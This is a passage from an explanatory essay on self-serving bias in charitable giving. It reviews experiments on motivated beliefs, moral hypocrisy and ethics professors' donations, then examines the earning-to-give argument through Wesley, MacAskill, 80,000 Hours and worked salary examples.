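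Nina could make both errors at once. She could refuse to fund a charity because it has a 5 per cent chance of failing, while keeping the bonus in shares that could easily lose a third of their value.

### Beliefs about impact and hardship

People can also give a little and feel that they have done enough if they exaggerate the benefits of cheap actions and play down those of expensive ones. In *Dodging high impact behavior with motivated beliefs?*, Stehr (2022) tested this with about 900 Americans online. In each round they had $40 and could give to either or both of two projects that supplied vitamin A to children. In the main comparison, one project cost $4 and supplied 8 doses, while the other cost $16 and supplied 32.

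People in Stehr's experiment had to infer the number of doses from a grid of 400 symbols. They looked at it for seven seconds and estimated how many symbols were pills, with ten pills standing for each dose. The cheap project's grid had 80 pills and the expensive one's had 320. When people estimated after donating, their average guesses were about 87 and 287, so they slightly overestimated the pills for the cheap project and underestimated those for the expensive one by more.

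Changes that should have affected a self-serving belief had little effect on these errors, even though the errors look self-serving. Stehr raised the bonus for an accurate guess from $2 to $20, asked for guesses before the donation instead of after it, changed the price of giving, and asked some people who had no chance to donate. None of this significantly changed what people believed.

An impartial person could make the same errors. Someone who has only glimpsed a crowded grid should treat their impression as unreliable and adjust it towards the number they would have expected beforehand. If they expected 200 pills and gave their impression three-quarters of the weight, an impression of 320 would become a guess of 290, and an impression of 80 would become 110. This is unbiased updating, which means combining new evidence with earlier expectations without favouring either answer. This explanation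 doesn't match the results exactly, because people were more accurate about the small number, but Stehr also suggests that imprecise perception pulled the large guesses towards the middle.

An error that benefits someone isn't enough to show that they wanted to make it. The researcher has to change what people want and see whether their beliefs change too. Exley did this by changing who got the certain payment, and people's valuations changed. Stehr tried several ways of changing what people wanted, but their beliefs stayed the same.

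A cautious reader might not read too much into Stehr's null result either, since only 20 participants received money based on their decisions, and counting pills leaves much less room for argument than Nina's estimate of what charities will need in 2036. But Stehr did find that when people wrote down their estimates before donating, the share who gave to both projects rose by 6 percentage points from 15 per cent. People may simply have found it hard to keep costs and benefits in mind at the same time.

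Beliefs about other people's hardship may be easier to distort. In *Empathy, Motivated Reasoning, And Redistribution*, Jia (2022) had people click inside a small red box at least four times a second. The task lasted either 100 or 500 seconds, and some participants did only the short version while others did both. In the last stage, everyone was assigned the short task and could take over some of the work of a partner assigned the long one. They also estimated how much more unpleasant the long task was, some after learning that they could help and others before.

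Knowing about the chance to help led people who had done only the short task to act more selfishly than people who had done both. The short-task group played down how unpleasant the long task was and took on less of their partner's work. Jia compares them to wealthy people who have never been poor. But the effect came from participants with average or below-average altruism, so it may be weaker among people who already give away a tenth of their income.

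### Deciding what is fair

A person can know all the facts and still choose a convenient rule. Spiekermann also describes an experiment by Konow (2000) in which pairs of participants each prepared ten letters for posting. Konow credited one member of each pair, the dictator, with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told everyone that the difference was arbitrary. The dictators then divided their pair's total earnings and kept 59 per cent on average.

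Next, Konow asked the dictators to divide money between two strangers who had done the same work and been credited at the same unequal rates. They now had nothing to gain, but on average they still gave more to the person with the higher rate. People who had never divided money for themselves split it equally. Some dictators had apparently come to believe in the rule that had just made them richer. They might also have sympathised with the stranger who resembled them, or wanted to look consistent, but the result is closer to rationalisation than anything in the Dana game, because dictators still favoured the rule when they no longer gained from it.

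People also overestimate how many others accept their rule. Spiekermann reports that Bicchieri and Chavez had one player propose how to split $10 with another. The proposer could offer $5 each, $8 for themselves and $2 for the other player, or a coin toss between those two splits. The toss was worth $6.50 on average to the proposer. Eighty-one per cent of proposers thought the toss was fair, compared with 51 per cent of receivers. Proposers expected 76 per cent of receivers to think it was fair.

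*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on legal disputes in which people were randomly assigned to be plaintiff or defendant. People weighed the information selectively, so each side's idea of a fair settlement leaned in its own favour. This made them more likely to fail to reach a deal, which can hurt both sides. The paper also reports similar evidence from pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Someone who was only pretending to find an offer unfair would have good reason to stop once the pretence threatened the deal, so many of these negotiators probably believed what they said.

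For *In a Very Different Voice*, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked participants to assign two tasks, one attractive and one dull, to themselves and someone they would never meet. Sixteen out of 20 took the attractive task, although only one said afterwards that this was the moral choice. In the next study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of them got the attractive task. Ten flips of a fair coin would produce a result at least that favourable only about once in a hundred times.

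Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes how people in experiments by Batson's team rated the morality of their own choices on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who flipped the coin and took the good task rated their choice at 7.11, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs at 3.56. The team then labelled the two sides of the coin, so nobody could be confused about what each side meant, and secretly watched. People still cheated, and those who did rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the good task without flipping.

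When there was a mirror in the room, the results of the coin flips no longer favoured the people who flipped. But when there was a mirror and the researchers hadn't mentioned giving each person an equal chance, four of the 14 participants said that taking the good task themselves was the most moral thing to do. This could be a small example of people changing a standard when they can't avoid noticing that they have broken it.

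Batson called this moral hypocrisy, meaning a wish to appear moral without making the sacrifice that being moral requires. But the participants may have flipped the coin hoping to win honestly, and started looking for an excuse only when they lost. Sie also doubts that they owed the stranger a coin toss. If you spot an expensive bracelet on the pavement a moment before someone else arrives, you don't normally offer to toss for it. On this view, the researchers made participants feel guilty by suggesting a principle that the participants wouldn't have applied in ordinary life. The groups were also tiny, so the exact ratings deserve little weight.

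### Good deeds as permission

Someone who gives away a tenth of their income might feel entitled to be selfish with the rest. Psychologists call this moral licensing, where a good deed makes a later selfish one easier. Stehr cites a 2013 study by Tiefenbeck and colleagues, in which residents used less water during a water-saving campaign but more electricity.

The replication record for moral licensing is poor. In 2014, Blanken and colleagues tried three times to reproduce a well-known experiment in which writing about one's own good qualities reduced donations to charity, and failed each time, including with a sample of 940. The following year, some of the same researchers published a meta-analysis of 91 studies and found a modest average effect. But Kuper and Bott concluded from a 2019 reanalysis that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, had probably inflated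 it. Licensing may still happen in some situations, but this evidence doesn't justify assuming that a pledge makes people greedier.

### Larger sums and different people

Dictators in the original Dana experiment could gain $1 by being selfish, and those in Exley and Kessler's online studies could gain 10 cents. Nina's bonus might be $50,000. The larger sum could make the problem better or worse. Grossman and Hua report that people are more willing to find out how their choice affects others when being fair costs them little, which suggests that large sums would make the problem worse. But people also have far more reason to investigate a decision about $50,000, so laziness and confusion should matter less.

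One experiment with larger sums found a fairly small effect. As Spiekermann describes it, Ockenfels and Werner recruited 701 people through the website of the German newspaper *Die Welt* and asked how they would divide €1,000 or €3,000. One randomly chosen pair got real money. A dictator with €3,000 could hand over €500 and let the receiver assume it was half of €1,000. When receivers couldn't find out the true amount, 7.6 per cent of dictators gave exactly €500, compared with 2.6 per cent when they could. These dictators were misleading someone else, so this is evidence about deceit more than self-deception.

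Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022), in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, asked a representative sample of 1,506 British adults to choose between real charities that reliably do some good and ones with a small chance of doing a great deal. People's general attitudes to risk and uncertainty barely predicted their choices. The study didn't test for excuses, and participants had less than £2 to give, but it suggests that behaviour in simple gambles may not predict how donors treat a charity working to prevent nuclear war. Grossman and Hua describe a 2025 study by Droz and colleagues on whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms. The results were mixed and depended on details of the design.

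None of these experiments recruited effective altruists as a group. They might be less biased than the average student, since they make a habit of looking up what their donations achieve, and both Exley and Jia found more bias among less generous people. But they might be more biased because they know more arguments that could justify keeping money. Researchers could test this directly by borrowing Exley and Kessler's idea of removing the personal stake. They could ask half of a group of effective altruists whether to invest their own bonus before giving it away, and the other half whether a stranger in the same position should. If the people deciding about their own money found the case for waiting stronger, that would be fairly good evidence of bias.

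## Whether training in ethics and reasoning protects against self-serving conclusions

People who have read a lot of moral philosophy and know the common cognitive biases by name might do better than the students in these experiments, and many effective altruists fit that description. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have run several studies of the behaviour of ethics professors, who have at least as much training in ethics as any other group.

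### Ethics professors and charity

In 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed professors in five American states. They heard back from 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers who specialised in something else and 167 professors outside philosophy. The answers about charity were:

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
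| Called giving 10% of income morally good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Thought the typical professor needn't give anything | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Share of income the rest thought a typical professor should give | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Reported giving nothing in 2008 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Share of income the rest reported giving in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

The ethicists had the highest standards, but they reported giving about as much as professors who had never studied ethics. They did report giving more than the other philosophers.

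Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't check reported donations against tax returns, but they built a small test of generosity into the survey. They offered half the professors a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing it. The offer raised the response rate from 59 to 67 per cent among philosophers who weren't ethicists and from 52 to 55 per cent among professors outside philosophy. Among ethicists, the rate was 59 per cent with or without the offer. The non-ethicist philosophers, who reported giving the least, therefore seemed to care most about the $10. I wouldn't conclude much from this, since $10 is very little money and even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

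They also checked some of the other answers. Over about a year, they sent professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Of the 122 professors who received all three and said they answered every student email, only 31 per cent replied to all of them. Some later explained that they had meant emails from students whose names they recognised. They also compared how often people said they ate meat with whether they had eaten it at their last evening meal. Of those who reported eating it once a week, 21 per cent had eaten it at that meal, but the figure should have been at most 14 per cent.

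Over half of the philosophers gave at least one suspicious answer, although an honest person could easily do the same, for example if they ate steak once a week and had it the night before the survey. Ethicists looked about as honest as the other philosophers. The reported donations are therefore probably a bit too high, but the comparison between the groups may still be fair.

These results don't support the hope that studying ethics makes people more generous, but they aren't good evidence of rationalisation either. If ethicists used their skills to excuse their own behaviour, their standards should have matched it more closely than other people's did. On charity, they matched less closely. The correlation between the share of income people thought a typical professor should give and the share they gave themselves was 0.33 for ethicists, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.62 for everyone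 else, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many ethicists seem to have believed in a demanding standard and failed to meet it. They may still have rationalised in private, for example by believing that the typical professor should give 6 per cent but that their own mortgage made them an exception.

Charity was unusual in this respect. Across all the topics in the survey, including voting and organ donation, the three groups matched their behaviour to their opinions about equally well. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a repeat of the survey among 417 German-speaking professors, in which the ethicists again behaved no better on most issues. A weakness of both surveys is that people choose to become ethicists. If the subject attracts people who find it hard to be good, studying it might have raised them to the average, although Schwitzgebel and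 Rust assume this didn't happen.

### Whether skill makes rationalising easier

Philosophical training could make people worse at judging their own case. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that an ethicist who wants to steal a library book can find a plausible excuse in half a dozen moral theories, while most people would have only one or two to draw on. Philosophical arguments also depend on many small judgements of plausibility, so slight biases can add up, as they did in Nina's vaccination estimate.

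Schwitzgebel and Ellis have some evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from rationalising. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers a series of moral dilemmas and found that the order of the dilemmas affected their verdicts as much as it affected other people's. The philosophers then tended to endorse general principles that fitted their verdicts, so they were defending answers that the order had helped to produce. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also suspect that Kant was rationalising when he argued that women and servants shouldn't have the vote.

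Knowing about bias may not help much either, because people can't see most of their own by looking inward. Nina might read a book on motivated reasoning, find no sign of it in her own thinking and become more confident that she should keep the bonus. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite research in which people thought they were less biased than others. In some cases, people who believed they were less biased were in fact more biased.

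They acknowledge that the people Singer persuaded to give away much of their money are an important counterexample. Few of these people can have wanted to be persuaded, since they would presumably have preferred to keep spending the money on phones and restaurant meals. Many effective altruists accepted this expensive conclusion before they encountered any of the convenient ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the whole philosophy is an excuse, but someone who sincerely accepts Singer's argument can still favour the most comfortable way of acting on it.

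### Numeracy and analytic thinking

Schwitzgebel and Ellis's claim that intelligence might increase bias relies partly on the work of Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale. For *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed Americans some invented results from a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
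| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who didn't use it. The cream looks good at first because 223 is the biggest number in the table, but people who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the lower recovery rate.

Other participants saw the same kind of table, but with results on whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. Numerate people in this group did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. They seemed to do the extra arithmetic mainly when the obvious answer was unwelcome, so the most numerate people disagreed most along party lines. Kahan's team called this motivated numeracy.

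Several later studies failed to find the motivated numeracy effect. In 2020, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version of the test on 746 Western Europeans, using immigration as the subject, and did not find it. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) did not find it either. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) lists five such failures, including a 2023 study by Stagnaro and colleagues that tried to fix the problems critics had found in earlier replications.

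Kahan has disputed at least one of the failed replications. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* found that people were biased in general, but not that more numerate people were more biased. Kahan objected that the study differed too much from the original to count as a replication. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), the study's lead author agreed that they should have used another word, and said that differences in sample size and in how much the data varied probably explained the result.

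With this many failures, it would be unwise to assume that effective altruists who are good at maths are especially biased, but that doesn't mean they are less biased than other people. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also cite a 2013 review by Stanovich, West and Toplak, which found that the tendency to favour one's own side had little to do with intelligence. Most of this research is about politics, where a voter loses almost nothing by being wrong, so it may not apply to Nina, who could lose $50,000 by reaching the right conclusion.

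### Cushman's defence of rationalisation

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalising can be useful. People often act from instinct, habit or custom, and then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Cushman thinks they can learn from this, because instincts and customs often contain useful information. A baby that pulls back from a high ledge by instinct may conclude that heights are dangerous, which is true and worth knowing even though it wasn't why the baby pulled back.

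Adults might learn about money in the same way. Suppose Nina has always felt uneasy when her savings fall below six months' rent, without knowing why. If she tells herself it's because she could lose her job, she has made up a reason, but it is a good one and may help her plan.

In a commentary on Cushman's paper, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg objected that this works only where people have had a chance to learn from their mistakes. Someone who drives to work every day soon finds out which habits are bad, but someone saving for retirement gets only one attempt. They might copy older colleagues who save little, without noticing that those colleagues have better pensions. Even plenty of feedback may not be enough. The Weinbergs write that their father apparently remained confident in his ability to pick stocks after 40 years of evidence to the contrary.

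Cushman replied by distinguishing "self-benefitting" rationalisation, which extracts useful information from habits and instincts, from "self-serving" rationalisation, which makes an action look better than it was. He expects self-serving rationalisation to make people's reasoning worse in general, so he isn't defending the kind that critics of effective altruism have in mind.

Another problem with applying Cushman's theory to charity is that he thinks instincts are useful because they helped people survive and have children. He leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. An instinct to hoard may have helped Nina's ancestors through hard winters, but it is no guide to whether malaria patients would be better off if she gave now or in 2036.

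Schwitzgebel and Ellis accept that rationalisers can be useful to others, because a community may benefit from someone who defends an unpopular idea whatever the objections. But they think the harms are greater. If Nina's friends refute her argument for investing first and she finds another one, they have wasted their time, because they never argued with her real reason.

### People who disapprove of bias

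A person's attitude to wishful thinking may matter more than their intelligence. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, asked people what they thought should influence their beliefs about facts. Many said it was fine for social, emotional and especially moral goals to influence what they believed, as well as accuracy. Psychologists have usually assumed that everybody disapproves of motivated reasoning and therefore has to hide it from themselves.

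In Jettinghoff's research, people who approved of social and emotional bias showed a self-serving bias, while people who disapproved of it showed no sign of one. This is encouraging, since effective altruists often talk about following the evidence. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict the research on people who think they are unbiased, because disapproving of bias is different from believing you are free of it. But Jettinghoff didn't assign people their attitudes, so we can't tell whether persuading someone to disapprove of wishful thinking would make them less prone to it.

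Jettinghoff's last two experiments are more worrying, because even people who said that only evidence should count were more willing to treat an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive. Nina may be wary of the thought that she'd like to keep the money, but much less suspicious of the thought that keeping it will save more children. Every financial argument in effective altruism comes with a moral motive like this.

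### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Ethics teaching can change what people do, at least for a while. In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Both groups read an article, could watch a video and discussed the subject in class for 50 minutes.

The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 in each group included meat. Afterwards the share fell to 45 per cent among the students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent among those who had studied charity. In a later experiment with different students, the share fell from 51 to 42 per cent.

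This experiment is better evidence than the survey of professors because the researchers chose who studied what and didn't rely on self-reports. It's odd that one class should affect what people eat more than a career in ethics does. In the 2009 survey, 60 per cent of ethicists thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, and 37 per cent of the ethicists said they had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Perhaps an argument has most effect when it is new, or perhaps the students were responding to the video or to each other. They could also order a bean burrito for about the same price as a beef one, whereas following Singer's argument about poverty means giving away a substantial amount of money.

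### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had given an organ, usually a kidney, to a stranger, and with 176 members of the public of similar age, gender and nationality.

The effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6 per cent of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5 per cent and the public 3.7 per cent. Both groups of altruists also volunteered more than the public. When they had to choose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger one for somebody else, both were more generous than the public, and the organ donors were the most generous. They also chose effective charities over ineffective ones more often than the public.

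If effective altruism were mainly an excuse for selfishness, it would be hard to explain why effective altruists reported giving away four times as much of their money as everyone else. But the average probably overstates how much a typical effective altruist gives. Law and colleagues relied on what people said they gave, and recruited partly through a Giving What We Can chat group, where many people would have pledged at least a tenth of their income. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points, which is larger than the average, so a few people who give away very large shares have probably raised the average.

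The effective altruists did better than the public on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong and on other tests of common reasoning errors. But they didn't score higher on a questionnaire about willingness to change one's mind. They were worse at recognising emotions in written statements, though their empathy was otherwise similar. None of the tests measured whether people reason fairly about their own money.

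Among the effective altruists, those who scored higher on reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income and volunteering less, as did those who said they were more willing to change their minds. This result fits the suspicion that clever people find better excuses. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think harder about what else they could do with the money.

There are innocent explanations too. The best reasoners might be students with little to spare, or might work for low pay at a charity and count that as their contribution. They might also be saving to give more later, which could be a sound plan or a rationalisation. The study recorded how much people said they gave, but not why they kept the rest, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

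It also gives little evidence of how effective altruists would behave with very large sums. Somebody who donates 15.6 per cent of a $60,000 salary gives up $9,360 a year, which is a real sacrifice. If the same person came to own $5 million in shares, accepting an argument for keeping the shares would let them keep more than 500 times as much money.

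## The argument for taking a high-paying job in order to donate

Earning to give means taking a high-paying job in order to donate much of the income. It is probably the best-known argument about money in effective altruism. The idea is much older than the movement, and the complaint that people follow only the part about earning money is also much older.

### John Wesley's three rules

John Wesley, the English clergyman who founded Methodism, had three rules about money: gain all you can, save all you can and give all you can. Conversable Economist's *John Wesley and the Origins of Earn to Give* (2022) treats him as a forerunner of today's donors. In *The Use of Money* (1760), Wesley set strict limits on the first rule. He said Christians should not take work that ruined their health or hurt their neighbours. He ruled out pawnbroking whatever good it might do, because nobody may "do evil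 that good may come".

Nearly thirty years later, Wesley wrote with bitter disappointment in *Causes of the Inefficacy of Christianity* (1789) that many Methodists gained all they could, but he doubted that even 500 of 50,000 gave all they could. Some had become a hundred times richer since joining, and he thought nine in ten of those who had grown rich were less devout as a result. One Methodist planned to leave his children £40,000, while Wesley reckoned about £2,000 would meet the immediate needs of all the society's poor.

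These numbers are a preacher's guesses. His explanation for them was that Christianity made people hardworking and thrifty, which made them rich, and that being rich made them self-indulgent. He also described how some London Methodists fasted until they damaged their health, and how others soon used this as a convenient excuse not to fast at all.

### MacAskill's argument

The philosopher Peter Unger revived the idea in his 1996 book *Living High and Letting Die*. He thought it would be admirable, and perhaps obligatory, for academics who could earn far more in business to do so and give away most of the extra. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) defends the idea at length and credits Unger with suggesting something similar in passing.

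In MacAskill's main example, a graduate called Sophie could earn an average of $50,000 a year as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. She could also take a lucrative job at $150,000 and donate two-thirds of it. Either way, she has $50,000 to live on. MacAskill gives four reasons for thinking she would do more good in the lucrative job:

1. Her $100,000 would pay for two charity workers, so she could replace herself and hire one more.
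2. She can give to the best charity she knows of, but she probably can't get a job there. MacAskill cites an estimate that the best health programmes do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one.
3. If she changes her mind about which cause is most important, she can redirect her donations more easily than she could change careers.
4. If she turns down the charity job, somebody else will do it nearly as well. If she turns down the lucrative job, whoever takes it will probably give very little to charity.

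The fourth reason is replaceability. It depends on counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. If Sophie would save ten lives a week at the charity and the next-best candidate would save nine, she adds only one life a week by taking the job.

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate in a lucrative job could fund two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one they would have joined, and that half the good from their own charity job would happen without them. These guesses make the lucrative job 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times better. Most of the advantage comes from the factor of ten, which applies only if Sophie would donate to an excellent charity but work for an ordinary one. If she could get a job at the excellent charity, the lucrative job would be only four times better.

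MacAskill also claims, more controversially, that donating from a well-paid job in a morally dubious industry is often better than donating from a harmless job that pays less. If Sophie became a petrochemical engineer, she would probably cause no more pollution than whoever would have taken the job instead, and might cause less. He excludes careers such as drug dealing and contract killing. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately made them inefficient and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But Schindler was acting in an emergency, whereas a graduate with an offer from an oil company can usually find other work. Wesley, who banned pawnbroking as harmful, would not have allowed a career in a dubious industry either.

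### What 80,000 Hours advises now

MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011. The career charity emphasised earning to give in its early years, but has done so less since about 2015, according to the EA Forum. 80,000 Hours apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) for sometimes having made replaceability look too simple. A charity that loses its first choice may hire nobody, or somebody much worse. The person who would have taken the job may also do good elsewhere. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) had already pointed out that one replacement sets off a chain of others.

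The charity still thinks replaceability supports earning to give, but only weakly. It thinks the stronger reasons are that some people are unusually good at making money and that donors can switch to whichever cause needs funds most.

80,000 Hours' current guide, *Earning to give*, doesn't present this career path as the best one for most people. It suggests earning to give mainly to those who suit a high-paying job and have no equally good way of helping directly. It advises them to choose work that is morally neutral or better and, where possible, to ask the charities they admire whether they would rather have their work or their money. People who earn to give typically donate 20 to 50 per cent of their salary. The forum post *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* reports that some readers wrongly concluded from the change of emphasis that 80,000 Hours thought earning to give was a bad option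 for almost everyone.

The guide also says that people may reasonably choose a well-paid job because they want to do it. I think this is healthy, because a programmer who openly enjoys the work doesn't need to claim that they chose it to help malaria patients.

### How much the donor keeps

Suppose Leah can earn $60,000 a year at a charity or $300,000 as a trader, before tax. This is how she would do as a trader:

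| Share given | Yearly donation | What she keeps | Compared with the charity salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,000 | $270,000 | 4.5 times |
| 30% | $90,000 | $210,000 | 3.5 times |
| 50% | $150,000 | $150,000 | 2.5 times |
| 80% | $240,000 | $60,000 | The same |

If she gives half, she donates more than twice what the charity would have paid her, and still has two and a half times as much for herself. She is no better off only if she gives 80 per cent, which we can call her neutral share. To derive it for anyone, let *H* be the high income, *A* the alternative income and *s* the share given away. The donor keeps (1 − *s*)*H*, and is no better off when this equals *A*. So:

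- *Neutral share* = 1 − *A*/*H*
- *Yearly private gain* = (neutral share − *s*) × *H*

For Leah, the neutral share is 1 − 60,000/300,000, or 80 per cent. If she gives 50 per cent, she gains 30 per cent of $300,000, or $90,000 a year.

In MacAskill's original example, Sophie gives two-thirds of her salary, which is exactly her neutral share (1 − 50,000/150,000), so she has no financial reason to prefer the lucrative job. People who give the shares that 80,000 Hours describes as typical often would have such a reason. Someone who gives 20 per cent is left with more money if the job pays more than 1.25 times the alternative, and someone who gives 50 per cent is left with more if it pays more than twice as much.

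The result depends heavily on which job Leah would otherwise take. The Centre for Effective Altruism's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) offered between $135,000 and $167,000. If Leah could get that job, her neutral share would be between 44 and 55 per cent, so giving half of a trader's salary would leave her about as well off financially as she would be in that job.

Tax can also change the figure. The formula works with pre-tax salaries if Leah can deduct her whole donation, because she would then pay tax on $60,000 in either job. If she couldn't deduct any of it and paid a flat 30 per cent, she would break even by giving $168,000, or 56 per cent of her salary. The formula ignores everything except money. Long hours and a miserable office would lower her neutral share, while work she loved would raise it.

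### Why the argument can be sound below the neutral share

Malaria patients lose nothing if Leah lives more comfortably than a charity worker. They are better off if her donations do more good than her work at the charity would have done. Suppose the charity tells her that having her instead of the next-best candidate is worth as much to it as $90,000 a year in donations. If her trading job does no harm, she does more good as a trader once she gives over 30 per cent of her salary. If she gives between 30 and 80 per cent, she is also richer than she would be at the charity.

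But if she takes the trading job and gives only the 10 per cent that Giving What We Can asks for, the charity gets $30,000, which is worth less to it than her work would have been.

The argument justifies Leah's choice of job but not the amount she keeps. If she raised her giving from 50 to 60 per cent, charities would get another $30,000 a year. She may have good reasons to stop at 50, such as children or the risk of burning out, but she needs to defend those separately. Otherwise she could go from believing that trading does more good than the charity job to believing that keeping $150,000 is part of doing the most good.

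Leah's private gain of $90,000 a year measures her financial stake in the choice, not how much the money influenced her. The figure also depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have become a trader anyway, donating half her salary makes her $150,000 a year worse off. Leah clearly isn't purely greedy, since a purely greedy person would take the job and donate nothing, but the extra $90,000 could still have affected how she compared the two jobs.

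### Where self-interest can enter

Replaceability is the easiest part to abuse because Leah can use it twice. She can tell herself that somebody else would otherwise do any harm she does as a trader and any good she'd do at the charity. 80,000 Hours warns against both mistakes, and in her case both favour the better-paid job. If she appears to do a lot of harm, she still does a lot even if her true impact is only half as large. If she beat the other candidates because she is better at the job, she might also do more harm in it than they would have done. Most moral theories outside consequentialism, which judges actions only by their results, also forbid harming someone who was about to suffer the same harm anyway, such as shooting someone whom a hitman is about to shoot.

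The estimated good from donating can also far exceed the estimated harm from a high-paying job. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* considers someone in finance who earns $200,000 and gives away $50,000. It assumes that a dollar does 80 times as much good at the Against Malaria Foundation as it does when given to a random American. The donations would then be worth as much as giving Americans $4 million, and would save about seven lives a year. By one rough estimate, a finance worker costs the American economy about $70,000 a year, so the good would be more than 50 times the harm.

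That comparison would change a lot if the people losing money were poor. In the same calculation, a dollar given to very poor people is worth 20 times as much as a dollar given to an American. If very poor people bore the $70,000 loss, the harm would be equivalent to $1.4 million, and the good would be less than three times as large. This could matter in practice, because one of MacAskill's examples is a trader whose speculation in wheat hurts the global poor. Leah might easily assume that only rich investors lose when she wins.

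A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre points out that donors can feel wholly responsible for the good they do, while their responsibility for harm feels lighter because they share it with colleagues. It also quotes someone who claimed to have spent more than thirty years on Wall Street and thought the mortgage securities industry had done more harm than its members could undo by donating everything they had ever made.

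80,000 Hours now advises against almost any job that directly does serious harm, even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm. It recommends special caution when the person weighing the harm against the donations would also gain money, influence or status.

Leah also has to predict how much she will give. If she gives half her salary for 20 years, she will donate $3 million, while her work would be worth $1.8 million to the charity over the same period. But if her enthusiasm fades and she stops after ten years, she will have given only $1.5 million, and the charity job would have been better. Predicting at 25 that she will be generous requires no sacrifice from her.

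### Reich's and Brooks's objections

The former US labour secretary Robert Reich attacked earning to give in *A grotesque distortion of philanthropy* (2022), shortly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He argues that MacAskill ignores the social costs of making a fortune and the corrupting effect of working among people who care only about profit. He also asks whether charity by the very rich might be "just a cover for their greed".

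The first charge isn't quite fair, since MacAskill discusses harmful jobs in detail, although he excuses them too readily. Donating half of a salary would be an expensive way for an ordinary trader to hide greed, since most traders give away very little and nobody asks them to explain why. Reich's suspicion makes more sense for a billionaire, who can give away most of a fortune, still be rich, and gain political influence from the gifts.

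Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, defends a narrower version of the idea. Most careers are morally permissible, and people have a good reason to prefer a better-paid one if they will really donate the extra. This seems right to me, but a great deal depends on whether they do donate it. Critics can also have convenient conclusions, since Chappell observes that comfortable academics have social and financial incentives to prefer moral views that reward saying the right things over giving money away.

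David Brooks of *The New York Times* was more worried about the donor. In a 2013 column, he discussed Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old who worked at a hedge fund, lived like a student and gave away much of his pay. Brooks accepted that Trigg was sincere and might save many lives. But he thought that people gradually become like their colleagues, so a donor would become "more hedge fund, less malaria". He also feared that such donors would learn to love humanity in general more than the people around them, and turn themselves into machines for redistributing money.

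I find the last two worries weaker. Plenty of parents do dull jobs to support their children without becoming machines, and Chappell thinks it would be self-indulgent to insist on helping in person if that meant helping less. Brooks's advice to look for work that people enjoy and that makes them better is pleasant, but we can't tell from it whether more children would survive.

His point about colleagues is much stronger. In a comment in *David Brooks from the NY Times writes on earning to give*, someone whose friends had made similar plans guessed that their average giving had fallen to 5 per cent or less. MacAskill replies that corruption would only show that some people are weak-willed, and that they could guard against this by making a public promise or signing a legally binding deed. This is a fair defence of earning to give in principle, but Leah needs to know what she will actually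 do, given any weakness of will. 80,000 Hours says it has seen many people keep giving over ten years with the help of pledges and like-minded friends, but it doesn't say how many stopped. It is more worried about people who try to become extremely rich, because they may be tempted to act unethically to protect their fortunes.

### Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise

Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple from Boston, have published their income and donations for years. Kaufman worked as a software engineer at Google, and the couple pledged 30 per cent of their income and usually aimed for 50. In December 2022, Kaufman said that they had given about $2 million over 13 years. About half went to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones. He estimated that this half had saved around 200 lives, assuming a cost of $5,000 per life.

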